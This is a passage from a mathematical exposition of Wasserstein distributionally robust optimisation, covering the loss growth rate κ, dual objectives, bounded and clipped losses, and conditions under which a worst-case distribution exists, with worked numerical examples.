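d(z, z_0)^p ≤ 2^(p−1) [ d(ẑ, z)^p + d(ẑ, z_0)^p ]

Set λ = 2^(p−1) L. Then for every starting point ẑ and destination z,

f(z) − λ d(ẑ, z)^p ≤ f(z_0) + M + λ d(ẑ, z_0)^p

The right-hand side does not involve z, so it is an upper bound on φ_λ(ẑ). The expectation of this bound under P̂ is finite because P̂ has a finite p-th moment. Therefore κ is at most 2^(p−1) L.

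A sharper inequality removes the factor 2^(p−1). For any η > 0 there is a constant C such that (a + b)^p ≤ (1 + η)a^p + C b^p for all non-negative a and b. Using this in the same argument gives κ ≤ (1 + η)L for every η, and therefore κ ≤ L. Since L only has to cover the growth at large distances, the result is an explicit formula. If the data space is unbounded and κ is finite,

κ = limsup, as d(z, z_0) → ∞, of max{0, f(z) − f(z_0)} / d(z, z_0)^p

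The limsup is the largest value that the ratio keeps coming close to, however far out one goes. It does not depend on z_0. The maximum with 0 is there because multipliers are non-negative, so a loss that falls in every direction has κ = 0.

The formula assumes that κ is finite because a loss can be unbounded near some point without affecting the ratio at large distances. Let f(z) = 1/|z| for z ≠ 0 and f(0) = 0, with a single data point at 1. The ratio tends to 0, but the adversary can move a little mass arbitrarily close to 0 and make the expected loss as large as desired, so κ = ∞. On a bounded space, κ is 0 if the loss is bounded above and ∞ if it is not.

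An early version of Gao and Kleywegt's paper defined κ as the limsup and set it to 0 on every bounded space. Chen and Paschalidis (2020) keep that convention in *Distributionally Robust Learning*. Both works assume an upper semicontinuous loss, which is bounded above on any closed and bounded subset of Euclidean space, so the convention causes no error there.

The proof uses the p-th moment only in the second direction. Every empirical distribution and every Gaussian has finite moments of all orders, so the assumption matters only for heavy-tailed nominal distributions. For example, let p = 2 and let P̂ have density 2/z³ for z ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 2 and an infinite second moment. Let the loss be z² if z is an integer and 0 otherwise. This loss never exceeds z², so it satisfies the inequality with z_0 = 0, L = 1 and M = 0, and its nominal expectation is 0 because the integers have probability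 zero. If the adversary rounds every point to the nearest integer, no point moves by more than 1/2, but the expected loss becomes infinite. Rounding only the points beyond some large K also makes the expected loss infinite, and increasing K makes the transport cost arbitrarily small. So κ = ∞ and the worst case is infinite at every positive radius, although the limsup is 1.

### The shape of the dual objective

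The dual objective h(λ) = λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] is infinite for λ below the growth rate κ and finite above it. If the limsup formula holds and λ < κ′ < κ, there are points arbitrarily far from the starting point at which the loss has risen by at least κ′d^p, where d is the distance moved. Subtracting the penalty λd^p leaves at least (κ′ − λ)d^p, which grows without bound as d increases, so h(λ) is infinite. Chen and Paschalidis use essentially this calculation to show that the optimal multiplier is at least κ.

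Above κ, h is finite and convex. It tends to infinity as λ grows, because φ_λ is never smaller than f and so h(λ) is at least λρ^p plus the nominal expected loss. As λ falls towards κ, h(λ) tends to h(κ), which may be finite or infinite. So h has a minimiser λ* in [κ, ∞).

The losses z and z + √z show the two kinds of behaviour at the lower end. With p = 1 and the data point at 0, the linear loss has its minimum at the edge, λ* = κ = 1. This edge case is the delicate one for the existence of a worst-case distribution. Adding the square root gives

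h(λ) = λρ + 1/(4(λ − 1)) for λ > 1

which tends to infinity at both ends. Its minimum is at λ* = 1 + 1/(2√ρ), strictly above κ, and equals ρ + √ρ.

A numerical search for λ has to stay above κ. Below κ, the maximisation over z has no solution, and a gradient method for finding the worst-case z diverges. The threshold also changes during training. For the loss (w·z)² with p = 2 and Euclidean distance, κ is ‖w‖², so a multiplier that works at one training step can be too small after ‖w‖ grows.

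### Squared loss

Let f(z) = z² on the real line, p = 2, and let m be the second moment of P̂, that is, the nominal expectation of Ẑ². The loss grows exactly as fast as the transport cost, so κ = 1. For λ > 1, the expression z² − λ(z − ẑ)² has its maximum at z = λẑ/(λ − 1), and substituting this value gives φ_λ(ẑ) = λẑ²/(λ − 1). The dual objective is therefore

h(λ) = λρ² + λm/(λ − 1) = λρ² + m + m/(λ − 1)

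Its derivative, ρ² − m/(λ − 1)², vanishes at

λ* = 1 + √m/ρ

and the minimum is

h(λ*) = (√m + ρ)²

With m = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best multiplier is λ = 3 and the worst-case expected loss is 2.25, against a nominal loss of 1. At this multiplier, the adversary does best by moving each ẑ to 1.5ẑ, which has an average transport cost of 0.25 = ρ² and gives an expected loss of 1.5² = 2.25. The upper bound also follows without duality. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the root mean square of Z is at most that of Ẑ plus that of Z − Ẑ, and so at most √m + ρ = 1.5, which bounds the expected loss by 2.25.

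The formula also shows how κ emerges at large radii. With m = 1, the best multiplier is 11 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.1 at ρ = 10. The worst-case loss rises from 1.21 to 121, but the loss per unit of budget ρ² falls from 121 to 1.21. Both the multiplier and this ratio approach 1. (With a regression residual in place of z, the same calculation leads to the penalties of robust regression.)

With p = 1 the same loss has an infinite worst case, as the earlier example with all the data at 0 showed: the adversary moves ever less mass ever further at the same cost. For ρ = 0.1:

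| Fraction moved | Distance | Average transport cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

The worst case remains infinite at a smaller radius. At ρ = 0.001, moving a fraction 10⁻¹² of the mass gives an expected loss of a million. Under order 2, the transport cost of each of these moves would equal the loss it adds, which is why κ = 1 there. A W_1 ball of any positive radius on the real line contains distributions with a finite mean and an infinite variance, whereas a W_2 ball contains none if its centre has a finite variance.

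The mismatch can distort training as well as make a bound useless. An example is linear regression with squared error (y − w·x)² and p = 1, where the adversary can move the features x but not the response y. If w ≠ 0, the loss grows quadratically in x, so the worst case is infinite. If w = 0, the loss does not depend on x, so the worst case is the average of y². Minimising over w therefore returns w = 0 at every positive radius, whatever the data. The remedy is to raise the order p.

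### Exponential loss

The loss f(z) = e^z on the real line grows faster than every power of z, so κ = ∞ for every finite order p. If all the data are at 0, an adversary can move a fraction (ρ/D)^p of the mass to the point D, which adds about (ρ/D)^p e^D to the expected loss. This tends to infinity as D grows, so the worst case is infinite.

With a higher order p, the worst case is still infinite, but mass must move further before the expected loss becomes large. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 10, using the whole budget on moves to D = 50 adds about 0.000005 to the expected loss, while using it on moves to D = 100 adds about 27 trillion. A numerical search limited to D ≤ 50 would return a worst case of about 1.105, which comes from shifting all the mass by 0.1, with no sign that the true value is infinite.

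Restricting z to a bounded range removes the difficulty by making the loss bounded. One can instead change the transport cost, because the duality theorem of Zhang and colleagues also covers costs that are not powers of a distance. If the data are at 0 and moving a unit of mass to z costs e^|z| − 1, the expected loss is at most 1 plus the average transport cost, so the worst case with budget t is 1 + t.

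### What an infinite growth rate means

At every positive radius, the worst case is finite exactly when κ is finite, and the primal and dual values agree in both cases. When κ is finite, the dual value is finite, and so is the primal value by weak duality. Gao and Kleywegt prove that both values are infinite when κ is infinite. This also follows from the supporting line in the Legendre-transform proof, because a finite worst case would give a multiplier λ at which the expectation of φ_λ is finite, and no such multiplier exists when κ is infinite.

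If strong duality means that the two values are equal, infinity included, then it holds at any positive radius even when the growth rate is infinite, as Gao and Kleywegt prove. By that definition, Chen and Paschalidis are wrong when they write in their regression paper that strong duality "fails to hold" in this case, an observation they credit to Gao and Kleywegt. Chen and Paschalidis repeat the phrase in their 2020 monograph.

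The statement is true if strong duality is defined to require a finite common value. It is also true at radius zero. The early version by Gao and Kleywegt contains a remark to that effect, which may be the source of the phrase. At radius zero the primal value is the nominal expected loss, which is 0 for z² with p = 1 and the data at 0, but the dual value is infinite because the penalised loss φ_λ(0) is infinite for every λ. However, radius zero is ordinary training, and neither work by Chen and Paschalidis restricts the statement to it.

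Gao and Kleywegt show that if κ is finite and the loss is upper semicontinuous, equality holds even at radius zero, although the dual may then have no minimiser. For example, if f(z) = z, p = 2 and the data are at 0, the dual objective at radius zero is 1/(4λ), which approaches the correct value of 0 only as λ tends to infinity.

At a positive radius, the growth rate affects whether the primal and dual values are finite, but not whether they are equal. The usual wording of the theorem can also mislead readers about this, because it puts both claims under one assumption. For example, Chen and Paschalidis correctly state in their monograph that if the growth rate is finite, the dual has a minimiser and the primal value equals the dual value, which is less than infinity.

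Their explanation of why a finite growth rate is necessary has a gap as well. It rests on a theorem that assumes |f(z_1) − f(z_2)| ≤ L d(z_1, z_2)^p for all pairs of points and concludes that the expected losses under two distributions differ by at most L times the p-th power of their Wasserstein distance. This shows that the condition is sufficient for a finite worst case, but not that it is necessary. The condition is also too strong for p > 1 on Euclidean space, because only constant functions satisfy it. If the segment between two points at distance D is divided into n equal steps, the total change in f is at most n · L(D/n)^p = L D^p / n^(p−1), which tends to 0 as n grows. The squared loss violates the pairwise condition for p = 2, although its growth rate is 1. Gao and Kleywegt's test avoids the problem by measuring distances from one fixed point and adding the constant M.

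### Choosing the order

Let p̲ be the infimum of the orders p ≥ 1 for which the ratio of f(z) − f(z_0) to d(z, z_0)^p stays bounded above at large distances. Gao and Kleywegt conclude from the infinite case that a meaningful robust problem needs an order of at least p̲. This threshold is 1 for linear growth and 2 for quadratic growth, and no finite order suffices for the loss e^z.

The rule gives only a necessary condition, so the case p = p̲ needs a separate check. The loss z² log(1 + z²) has p̲ = 2, because any power above 2 eventually outgrows it. But at p = 2 the ratio of the loss to the transport cost is log(1 + z²), which is unbounded, so κ is infinite and p must be greater than 2.

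Suppose the loss is bounded on bounded sets and the nominal distribution has enough finite moments. Then κ is infinite when the order p is below the threshold and 0 when p is above it. It can be positive and finite only when p equals the threshold. For the loss z², κ is infinite for p < 2, equal to 1 for p = 2 and 0 for p > 2.

When the loss grows slowly enough for several orders to give a finite worst case, the choice among them can still change its value considerably. At a fixed radius, a higher order gives a smaller ball, because the mean of the distances moved never exceeds the p-th root of the mean of their p-th powers. For the earlier loss, which is 0 up to z = 1 and z − 1 beyond it, with the data at 0, the worst case for p = 1 is ρ, which the adversary approaches by moving very little mass very far. For p = 2 and ρ up to 2, the worst case is only ρ²/4, which the adversary attains by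 moving a fraction ρ²/4 of the mass to z = 2. At ρ = 0.1, the two values are 0.1 and 0.0025. Someone worried about rare, extreme data points has reason to choose the lower order, while someone who expects small errors throughout the data has reason to choose the higher one.

Heavy tails are another reason not to choose a higher order p than the loss requires. If the distribution that produced the data has an infinite p-th moment, its W_p distance from every empirical distribution is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains it. Choosing p = 2 excludes every distribution with infinite variance. For a loss that grows only linearly, p = 1 gives a finite worst case and excludes only distributions with an infinite first moment.

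### A growth rate of zero

In their regression paper, Chen and Paschalidis give a different reason for choosing p = 1. They correctly observe that the growth rate of the absolute residual is zero for any p > 1, since the residual grows only linearly. But they wrongly conclude that a growth rate of zero removes the Wasserstein ball from the problem and leaves an optimisation over a single distribution.

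The worst case can exceed the nominal loss even when κ = 0, as the linear loss with p = 2 shows. If f(z) = z and the data are at 0, the penalised loss z − λz² has maximum 1/(4λ), which is finite for every λ > 0, so κ = 0. The nominal loss is 0, but the worst case is ρ. For f(z) = bz with b ≠ 0 and a nominal distribution with mean μ, the same calculation gives λ* = |b|/(2ρ) and a worst case of bμ + |b|ρ. This exceeds the nominal loss by |b|ρ, which is 1.5 for b = 3 and ρ = 0.5.

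The same happens with the absolute residual itself. Let g be the dual norm of (−β, 1). Moving an example (x, y) by a distance s raises its absolute residual by at most gs, and some direction always achieves this maximum. For p = 2 this gives φ_λ = |y − β·x| + g²/(4λ), and minimising over λ gives the average absolute residual plus gρ, which is the objective that Chen and Paschalidis obtain for p = 1. In fact every finite order gives this objective when the adversary may move examples anywhere in Euclidean space, so the problem they rejected as empty is identical to the one they solved. The order-p ball lies inside the order-1 ball of the same radius, so its worst case cannot be larger, and both balls contain the distribution obtained by shifting every example by ρ in its worst direction, which raises the average absolute residual by gρ.

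The error probably comes from applying a formula for p = 1 to larger p. The penalty in that formula is κρ because the optimal multiplier λ* equals the growth rate κ when p = 1. For p > 1, κ is only a lower bound on λ*, and in the linear example λ* is positive while κ is 0. In that example V(t) = bμ + |b|√t, whose slope is steep for small budgets t and falls to 0 as t grows. κ describes the slope only in the limit of large t, whereas a typical radius corresponds to a small t.

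Whatever the value of κ, if P̂ is an empirical distribution, the worst case equals the average training loss at a positive radius only when every training example already has the largest possible loss. Since V is nondecreasing and concave, equality at one positive radius makes V constant for all budgets. With a large enough budget, the adversary can move every example to any chosen point, so no possible data point has a loss above the training average. Every training example must therefore have a loss equal to that average, which is the largest possible loss.

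## What does a bounded loss guarantee?

A loss that never exceeds some number B cannot grow faster than any transport cost, so its growth rate is zero for every order p. Examples include the 0-1 loss of a classifier and any loss clipped at a fixed level. For such losses the worst-case expected loss is always finite, but it may depend more on B than on the data, and at a large radius it may equal B.

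### The corollary and its proof

Suppose the data space is a complete separable metric space, as in Gao and Kleywegt's theorem. Suppose also that f is measurable, f(z) ≤ B for every z, and the nominal expectation of f is finite. Then the growth rate κ is 0, and the worst-case expected loss equals the dual value for every order p ≥ 1 and every radius ρ > 0. This value lies between E_P̂[f] and B.

For the proof, take any λ ≥ 0. The penalty λ d(ẑ, z)^p is never negative, so f(z) − λ d(ẑ, z)^p ≤ B for every z, and therefore φ_λ(ẑ) ≤ B. Since φ_λ is also never below f, averaging gives

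E_P̂[f(Ẑ)] ≤ E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] ≤ B for every λ ≥ 0

The expectation is finite for every multiplier, so κ = 0 and, by the duality theorem, the equality holds at every positive radius. The dual objective is at most B at λ = 0 and at least E_P̂[f] for every λ, so the optimal value lies between E_P̂[f] and B.

If the loss is bounded above by B, its average under any distribution is at most B, so the worst case is finite and no duality is needed to prove it. The corollary also shows that the dual objective is finite even at λ = 0, so a numerical search over λ no longer has to stay above an unknown threshold.

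Unlike the general test for a finite growth rate, the corollary requires no moment condition on P̂, because the same constant bounds φ_λ(ẑ) at every ẑ. For example, P̂ can be a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) states a narrower version, which assumes that both the loss and the space are bounded. The paper derives it from Gao and Kleywegt's test, f(z) − f(z_0) ≤ L d(z, z_0)^p + M, taking L to be the diameter of the space and M to be the bound on the loss. The direct proof does not require a bounded space.

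Only the upper bound on f matters for κ. The loss f(z) = 1 − z² has no lower bound, but φ_λ ≤ 1 and κ = 0. If P̂ is a standard normal distribution and p = 2, the adversary raises the expected loss by shrinking every point towards 0, and the worst case is 1 − (1 − ρ)² for ρ ≤ 1. The lower tail matters only through the nominal expectation. If P̂ is a Cauchy distribution, the loss −|z| has expectation minus infinity under P̂ and under every other distribution in a W_1 ball around it, because moving the mass by at most ρ on average cannot make the mean of |Z| finite.

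Strong duality is guaranteed only at a positive radius, even for a bounded loss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single data point at 0 and a loss that is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 at radius zero, but 1 at any positive radius because the adversary can move all the mass slightly away from 0. The dual value is 1 at every radius, so it differs from the worst-case loss at radius zero.

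### An interval for the multiplier

The dual objective h(λ) = λρ^p + E_P̂[φ_λ(Ẑ)] is at most B at λ = 0, so its minimum is at most B as well. Since φ_λ ≥ f, h(λ*) is also at least λ*ρ^p + E_P̂[f]. Combining the two gives

λ* ≤ (B − E_P̂[f]) / ρ^p

The search for the best multiplier can therefore start with the interval from 0 to this number. With B = 1, a nominal loss of 0, ρ = 0.1 and p = 2, the interval is [0, 100], and halving it 17 times reduces its width to below 0.001.

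Geometrically, λ* is a slope of the concave function V(t), the worst-case loss with budget t, at t = ρ^p. This slope cannot exceed the average slope of V between 0 and t, and V rises by at most B − E_P̂[f] over that range. At a small radius the bound can be far too large, because it allows for V reaching B within a tiny budget. The search can tighten the bound, because if h takes the value v at some multiplier, the same argument gives λ* ≤ (v − E_P̂[f]) / ρ^p.

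Bounds on φ_λ and λ* also help to control sampling error, which here is the difference between the worst case around the distribution that produced the data and the worst case around N independent draws from it. If the loss lies between 0 and B, so does φ_λ for any fixed λ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average of φ_λ then differs from its expectation by more than s with probability at most 2exp(−2Ns²/B²). Xu and colleagues use the inequality in this way.

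The best λ depends on the sample, so a bound for one fixed λ is not enough. Both optimal multipliers lie in [0, B/ρ^p], and φ_λ never increases with λ, so it is enough to control the error at about B/s multipliers, spaced so that the expectation of φ_λ falls by at most s from one to the next. With B = 1, N = 10,000 and s = 0.03, the two worst-case values differ by more than 0.06 with a probability of at most about one in a million. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the data. It assumes that the parameters w are fixed, so a model trained on the same sample needs a bound that covers all candidate values of w at once.

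### The 0-1 loss in numbers

Put half of the nominal mass at 0 and half at 1 on the real line. Let the loss be 1 for z ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise, with p = 1 and ρ = 1. From the point 0, the adversary either stays, for a penalised value of 0, or moves to 2, for a value of 1 − 2λ. From the point 1 the choice is between 0 and 1 − λ. Writing (a)₊ for the larger of a and 0, the dual is the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

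λ + ½(1 − 2λ)₊ + ½(1 − λ)₊

The slope of this function is −0.5 for λ < 0.5, 0.5 for λ between 0.5 and 1, and 1 for λ > 1. Its minimum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, at λ = 0.5.

One can check this without the dual. Every unit of mass that reaches 2 adds the same loss, so the adversary should move the nearest mass first. Moving the half at 1 uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of the budget. Mass at 0 uses 2 per unit, so the remaining 0.5 moves a mass of 0.25. In total, 0.75 of the mass reaches 2, which agrees with the dual. The multiplier is the loss added per unit of budget at the margin, which is 1/2 = 0.5 for mass moved from 0.

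At other radii, the worst case and the multiplier are:

| Radius ρ | Worst-case loss | Optimal λ | Upper bound on λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | anything from 0.5 to 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The multiplier is not unique at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1.5, where the adversary has just finished moving one of the two points and V has a kink.

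The same reasoning covers any 0-1 loss. Let D(ẑ) be the distance from ẑ to the set where the loss is 1. Then φ_λ(ẑ) is the larger of 1 − λD(ẑ)^p and 0, and the adversary moves mass in order of increasing D. Zhang and colleagues apply this to chance constraints, which here require the probability of failure to be at most β under every distribution in the ball. They express the condition through conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction β of outcomes. Equivalently, ρ^p may not exceed the transport cost of moving the nearest fraction β of the mass into the failure set. In the example, β = 0.1 allows a radius of at most 0.1. They also note that the constraint is infeasible for every β below 1 once ρ^p reaches the average of D^p. That average is 1.5 here, the radius at which the worst case in the table reaches 1.

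### Ways to make a loss bounded

There are several common ways to obtain a bound.

- Clipping replaces f with min(f, B), which gives the same bound for every model.
- A continuous loss on a compact data space has a maximum. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form such a space, and the cross-entropy loss of a network with continuous activations and fixed finite weights is continuous on it. The maximum depends on the weights and can grow during training.
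- Bounds on features and parameters together bound many losses. If ‖x‖ ≤ R and ‖w‖ ≤ S, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) with labels y = ±1 is at most log(1 + e^(RS)). Xu and colleagues bound a preference loss for language models in this way.

In each case the bound has to hold at every point the adversary can reach. A loss that stays below 5 on all the training examples may be unbounded elsewhere. Likewise, a bound on the features helps only if the data space excludes features that exceed it.

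A bounded data space does not guarantee a finite worst case, because κ is still infinite if the loss has no upper bound. For example, let z be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event that then happened. The loss is −log z for z > 0 and some finite value at z = 0, and all the data are at 0.5. With p = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move 2 per cent of the mass arbitrarily close to 0, because the mass moves at most 0.5 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The loss on that mass grows without limit as z approaches 0, so the worst case is infinite. Raising the order p helps when a loss grows too fast at large distances, but it does not help here.

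The problem would not show up in a numerical search over positive values of z, which in double precision would return a worst case of about 15.6. That figure is an artefact of the number format, whose smallest positive number, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, has a loss of about 744. If the forecaster may not report probabilities below 0.001, and the data space excludes them too, the loss is at most about 6.9 and the corollary applies. The compactness argument does not cover the original loss because that loss is not continuous at 0.

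### What the clipping level decides

The squared loss has an infinite worst case when p = 1, and clipping makes it finite. Let f(z) = min(z², B), with all the data at 0 and p = 1. Between 0 and √B, the function z² − λz is convex in z, so its maximum over that interval is at one of the two ends. Beyond √B the loss is constant and the penalty keeps rising. Therefore φ_λ(0) is the larger of 0 and B − λ√B, and the dual objective is

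h(λ) = λρ + (B − λ√B)₊

If ρ ≤ √B, the minimum is at λ = √B and equals ρ√B. The adversary attains this value by moving a fraction ρ/√B of the mass to √B. If ρ > √B, the minimum is at λ = 0 and equals B.

With ρ = 0.1, the worst case is 1 for B = 100, 10 for B = 10,000 and 100 for B = 1,000,000. The data and the radius are the same in all three cases. Clipping only determines how far out the adversary goes. The growth rate κ is 0 at every clipping level, so it doesn't indicate how large the worst case is.

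For p = 2, by contrast, the penalised loss φ_λ(0) is (1 − λ)B for λ < 1 and 0 for λ ≥ 1, and the worst case is ρ² for every B ≥ ρ². The clipping level has no effect until the radius reaches √B, because the unclipped loss already has a finite worst case.

More generally, for a non-negative loss the clipped worst case rises to the unclipped one as B tends to infinity, so it grows without limit if the unclipped value is infinite. Recomputing the worst case with a much larger B is therefore a useful check on whether the unclipped value is finite, though stability over a limited range of B does not prove that it is.

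The clipping level also affects training. Take linear regression with the loss min((y − w·x)², B) and p = 1, and let the adversary move x anywhere in Euclidean space but not change y. Without clipping, the worst case is infinite unless w = 0. With clipping, consider an example with residual r, where |r| < √B. The adversary gains most per unit of distance by moving it until the squared residual reaches B. This takes a distance of (√B − |r|)/‖w‖ and adds a loss of B − r², so the gain per unit of distance is

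‖w‖(√B + |r|)

which lies between ‖w‖√B and 2‖w‖√B. As long as the budget is too small to bring every example to the clipping level, the worst case exceeds the average clipped loss by between ρ‖w‖√B and 2ρ‖w‖√B. The clipping level thus acts as part of the regularisation strength. At ρ = 0.1, raising B from 100 to 10,000 changes the penalty from between ‖w‖ and 2‖w‖ to between 10‖w‖ and 20‖w‖, as long as the budget stays below that limit. Someone who chose B only to keep the theory finite has also chosen how strongly training shrinks the coefficients.

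At a large radius, different models can have the same worst-case loss. Once ρ^p is at least the average cost of moving every example to a point with loss B, the worst-case loss is B. In the 0-1 example this happens at ρ = 1.5. A second classifier whose errors begin at z = 3 instead of z = 2 is safer for these data, since the average distance from an example to the nearest error is 2.5. At ρ = 1 its worst-case loss is 0.5, against 0.75 for the first classifier. At ρ = 3 both have a worst-case loss of 1, so minimising the worst-case loss gives no reason to prefer either.

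## Does any distribution reach the worst case?

If the radius is positive and the growth rate κ is finite, the dual has a minimiser λ*. The primal problem may still have no solution, because distributions in the ball can have expected losses arbitrarily close to the worst case without any of them attaining it.

### Mass that escapes to infinity

The earlier loss f(z) = max(0, z − 1), with a single data point at 0 and p = 1, is the standard example. Its growth rate κ and optimal multiplier λ* are both 1, and the worst-case value is ρ.

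To approach this value, the adversary moves a small fraction q of the mass to ρ/q, which gives an expected loss of ρ − q. For ρ = 0.5:

| Fraction moved | Destination | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.499 |

No distribution in the ball attains 0.5. The loss never exceeds |z|, and the mean of |Z| is at most 0.5, so an expected loss of 0.5 would require f(Z) = |Z| with probability one. But f(z) = |z| only at z = 0, where the loss is 0. As q shrinks, the moved mass vanishes and the distributions in the table converge to the nominal distribution, which has an expected loss of 0.

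The obstacle is the stretch from 0 to 1, where moving an example raises the loss by less than the distance moved. A single example at or beyond 1 would remove this obstacle. With N examples, the adversary could move that example by Nρ, at an average transport cost of ρ, and raise the average loss by exactly ρ. No distribution in the ball can raise it further, because the slope of f never exceeds 1.

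The same happens with the hinge loss of a linear classifier, max(0, 1 − y w·x), if w ≠ 0, p = 1 and the adversary may move x anywhere in Euclidean space but not change the label y. A worst-case distribution then exists if and only if at least one training example has y w·x ≤ 1.

### When a worst-case distribution exists

A worst-case distribution must satisfy the two conditions for equality in weak duality. Some coupling must send all the mass to maximisers of f(z) − λ* d(ẑ, z)^p, and that coupling must use the full budget ρ^p unless λ* = 0. Blanchet and Murthy state these conditions for more general transport costs in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. They add that if λ* = 0 and the loss has a maximum, the worst-case distribution puts all its mass on points where the loss is largest. If λ* > 0 and almost every starting point has only one maximiser, the optimal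 coupling is unique.

A worst-case distribution therefore exists when the maximisers lie at suitable distances from the data. Gao and Kleywegt make this precise with necessary and sufficient conditions, assuming that κ is finite, the loss is upper semicontinuous and closed bounded sets are compact, as they are in Euclidean space. For each starting point ẑ, let c_min(ẑ) and c_max(ẑ) be the smallest and largest transport costs from ẑ to a maximiser of f(z) − λ* d(ẑ, z)^p. There are three cases.

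- **λ* > κ.** If the dual has such a minimiser, a worst-case distribution exists. Because the dual objective has its minimum there, its slopes on either side put ρ^p between E_P̂[c_min] and E_P̂[c_max]. The adversary can therefore send some of the mass to the nearest maximisers and the rest to the furthest, in proportions that use exactly ρ^p.
- **λ* = κ > 0, with no other minimiser.** A worst-case distribution exists exactly when almost every starting point has a maximiser and E_P̂[c_min] ≤ ρ^p ≤ E_P̂[c_max]. The dual objective is infinite to the left of κ, so there is no slope on that side to guarantee the upper inequality. In the example above, the only maximiser at λ* = 1 is 0, so c_max = 0 and the inequality fails at every positive radius.
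- **λ* = κ = 0, with no other minimiser.** A worst-case distribution exists exactly when the loss has a maximum and the average cost of moving each point to the nearest place where the loss is largest is at most ρ^p. The adversary may leave part of the budget unused. For the loss max(0, 1 − z²) with the data point at 0, the nominal distribution is itself the worst case.

The requirements in the last case hold automatically. If λ = 0 minimises the dual, the worst-case expected loss equals the supremum of f, so f is bounded above. The adversary can move at most a fraction (ρ/D)^p of the mass further than D. This fraction vanishes as D grows, and because f is bounded above, the mass moved that far adds nothing to the expected loss in the limit. A sequence of distributions whose expected losses approach the supremum therefore has a subsequence that converges to a distribution in the ball, and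 this limit attains the supremum by upper semicontinuity.

So, under the same assumptions, a worst-case distribution always exists when κ = 0. It can fail to exist only if λ* = κ > 0, which requires a loss that grows at the same rate as the transport cost. This explains an assumption made by Chen and colleagues, who consider losses that are maxima of finitely many concave functions and so grow at most linearly. They need no further growth condition for p > 1, but for p = 1 they require the loss to grow more slowly than the distance raised to some power below 1, and they treat linear growth separately.

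Even when κ is positive, its value alone does not determine whether any distribution attains the worst-case value. Gao and Kleywegt compare the losses 1 + z − 1/(z + 1) and 1 + z + 1/(z + 1) on the half-line z ≥ 0, with the data point at 0 and p = 1. Both have κ = 1. With the minus sign, the slope of the loss is always above 1 and falls towards it, so shorter moves gain more per unit of distance. The best multiplier is 1 + 1/(ρ + 1)², which is above κ, and moving all the mass to ρ attains the worst-case value. With the plus sign, the slope is always below 1 and rises towards it, so longer moves gain more per unit of distance. The worst-case value is 2 + ρ, and no distribution attains it.

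At ρ = 1, moving all the mass to 1 in the plus case gives an expected loss of 2.5, short of the supremum of 3. An early version of Gao and Kleywegt's paper wrongly gives this distribution as the worst case, and the later version corrects the error.

Whether a worst-case distribution exists can also depend on the radius. If f(ẑ) < φ_κ(ẑ) for a positive share of the data, meaning that some move raises the loss by more than κ per unit of budget, then λ* > κ for all sufficiently small radii, and a worst-case distribution exists at those radii. Take a loss that rises with slope 2 from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 0.5, stays at 1 until z = 3 and then rises with slope 1. With all the data at 0, p = 1 and the data space z ≥ 0, the adversary attains the worst case for ρ ≤ 0.5 by moving a fraction 2ρ of the mass to 0.5. For larger ρ, the adversary can move all the mass to 0.5 and still have budget left.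 It can then approach the worst-case value of 0.5 + ρ by sending a shrinking share of the mass farther and farther away, but no distribution attains that value.

### What the two assumptions contribute

Upper semicontinuity rules out losses that jump up only after a boundary. In the beam example with a budget of 0.3, the beam fails only beyond z = 1, so no distribution attains the supremum of 0.3. If the beam also fails at z = 1, the loss is upper semicontinuous, and moving 30 per cent of the mass to 1 attains the same supremum. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, for a 0-1 loss and a positive radius, including the boundary in the failure region never changes the worst-case probability.

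Compactness ensures that a sequence of ever better destinations at bounded distance has a limit. Without it, there may be no best destination even if λ* > κ. Let the data space be the integers 0, 1, 2, ..., with distance 1 between any two different integers. Let the loss be 0 at 0 and 1 − 1/n at each n ≥ 1, with the data point at 0, p = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Then κ = 0 and λ* = 1. Moving half the mass to n gives an expected loss of (1 − 1/n)/2, which approaches 0.5 as n grows but never reaches it. No mass escapes to infinity, since every destination is at distance 1, but there is always another destination with a slightly higher loss.

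### At most N + 1 points

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for N equally weighted examples, then one exists with at most N + 1 points. It is formed by moving at least N − 1 of the examples whole, each to a maximiser of its own penalised problem, and splitting at most one example between two maximisers. Leaving an example in place counts as moving it whole.

The proof starts from the general result, which gives a worst-case distribution in which each example has a near destination and a far one, so there may be up to 2N points. Let s_i be the fraction of example i that goes to the far destination. The expected loss and the transport cost are both linear in these fractions, so choosing them is a linear programme in N variables, with the limits 0 ≤ s_i ≤ 1 and one budget constraint. Such a programme has an optimal solution at a corner, where at least N constraints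 hold with equality. At most one of these is the budget constraint, so at least N − 1 of the fractions are 0 or 1.

The 0-1 loss illustrates the structure. Suppose that a machine part fails if its measurement is at most 0 or at least 10, that four parts measure 1, 3, 6 and 8, and that p = 1 and ρ = 1. The average distance moved can be at most 1, so the adversary can move the four measurements by a total of at most 4. It starts with the ones closest to failure.

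| Measurement | Distance to failure | Worst-case move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | moves whole to 0 |
| 8 | 2 | moves whole to 10 |
| 3 | 3 | one third moves to 0, the rest stays |
| 6 | 4 | stays |

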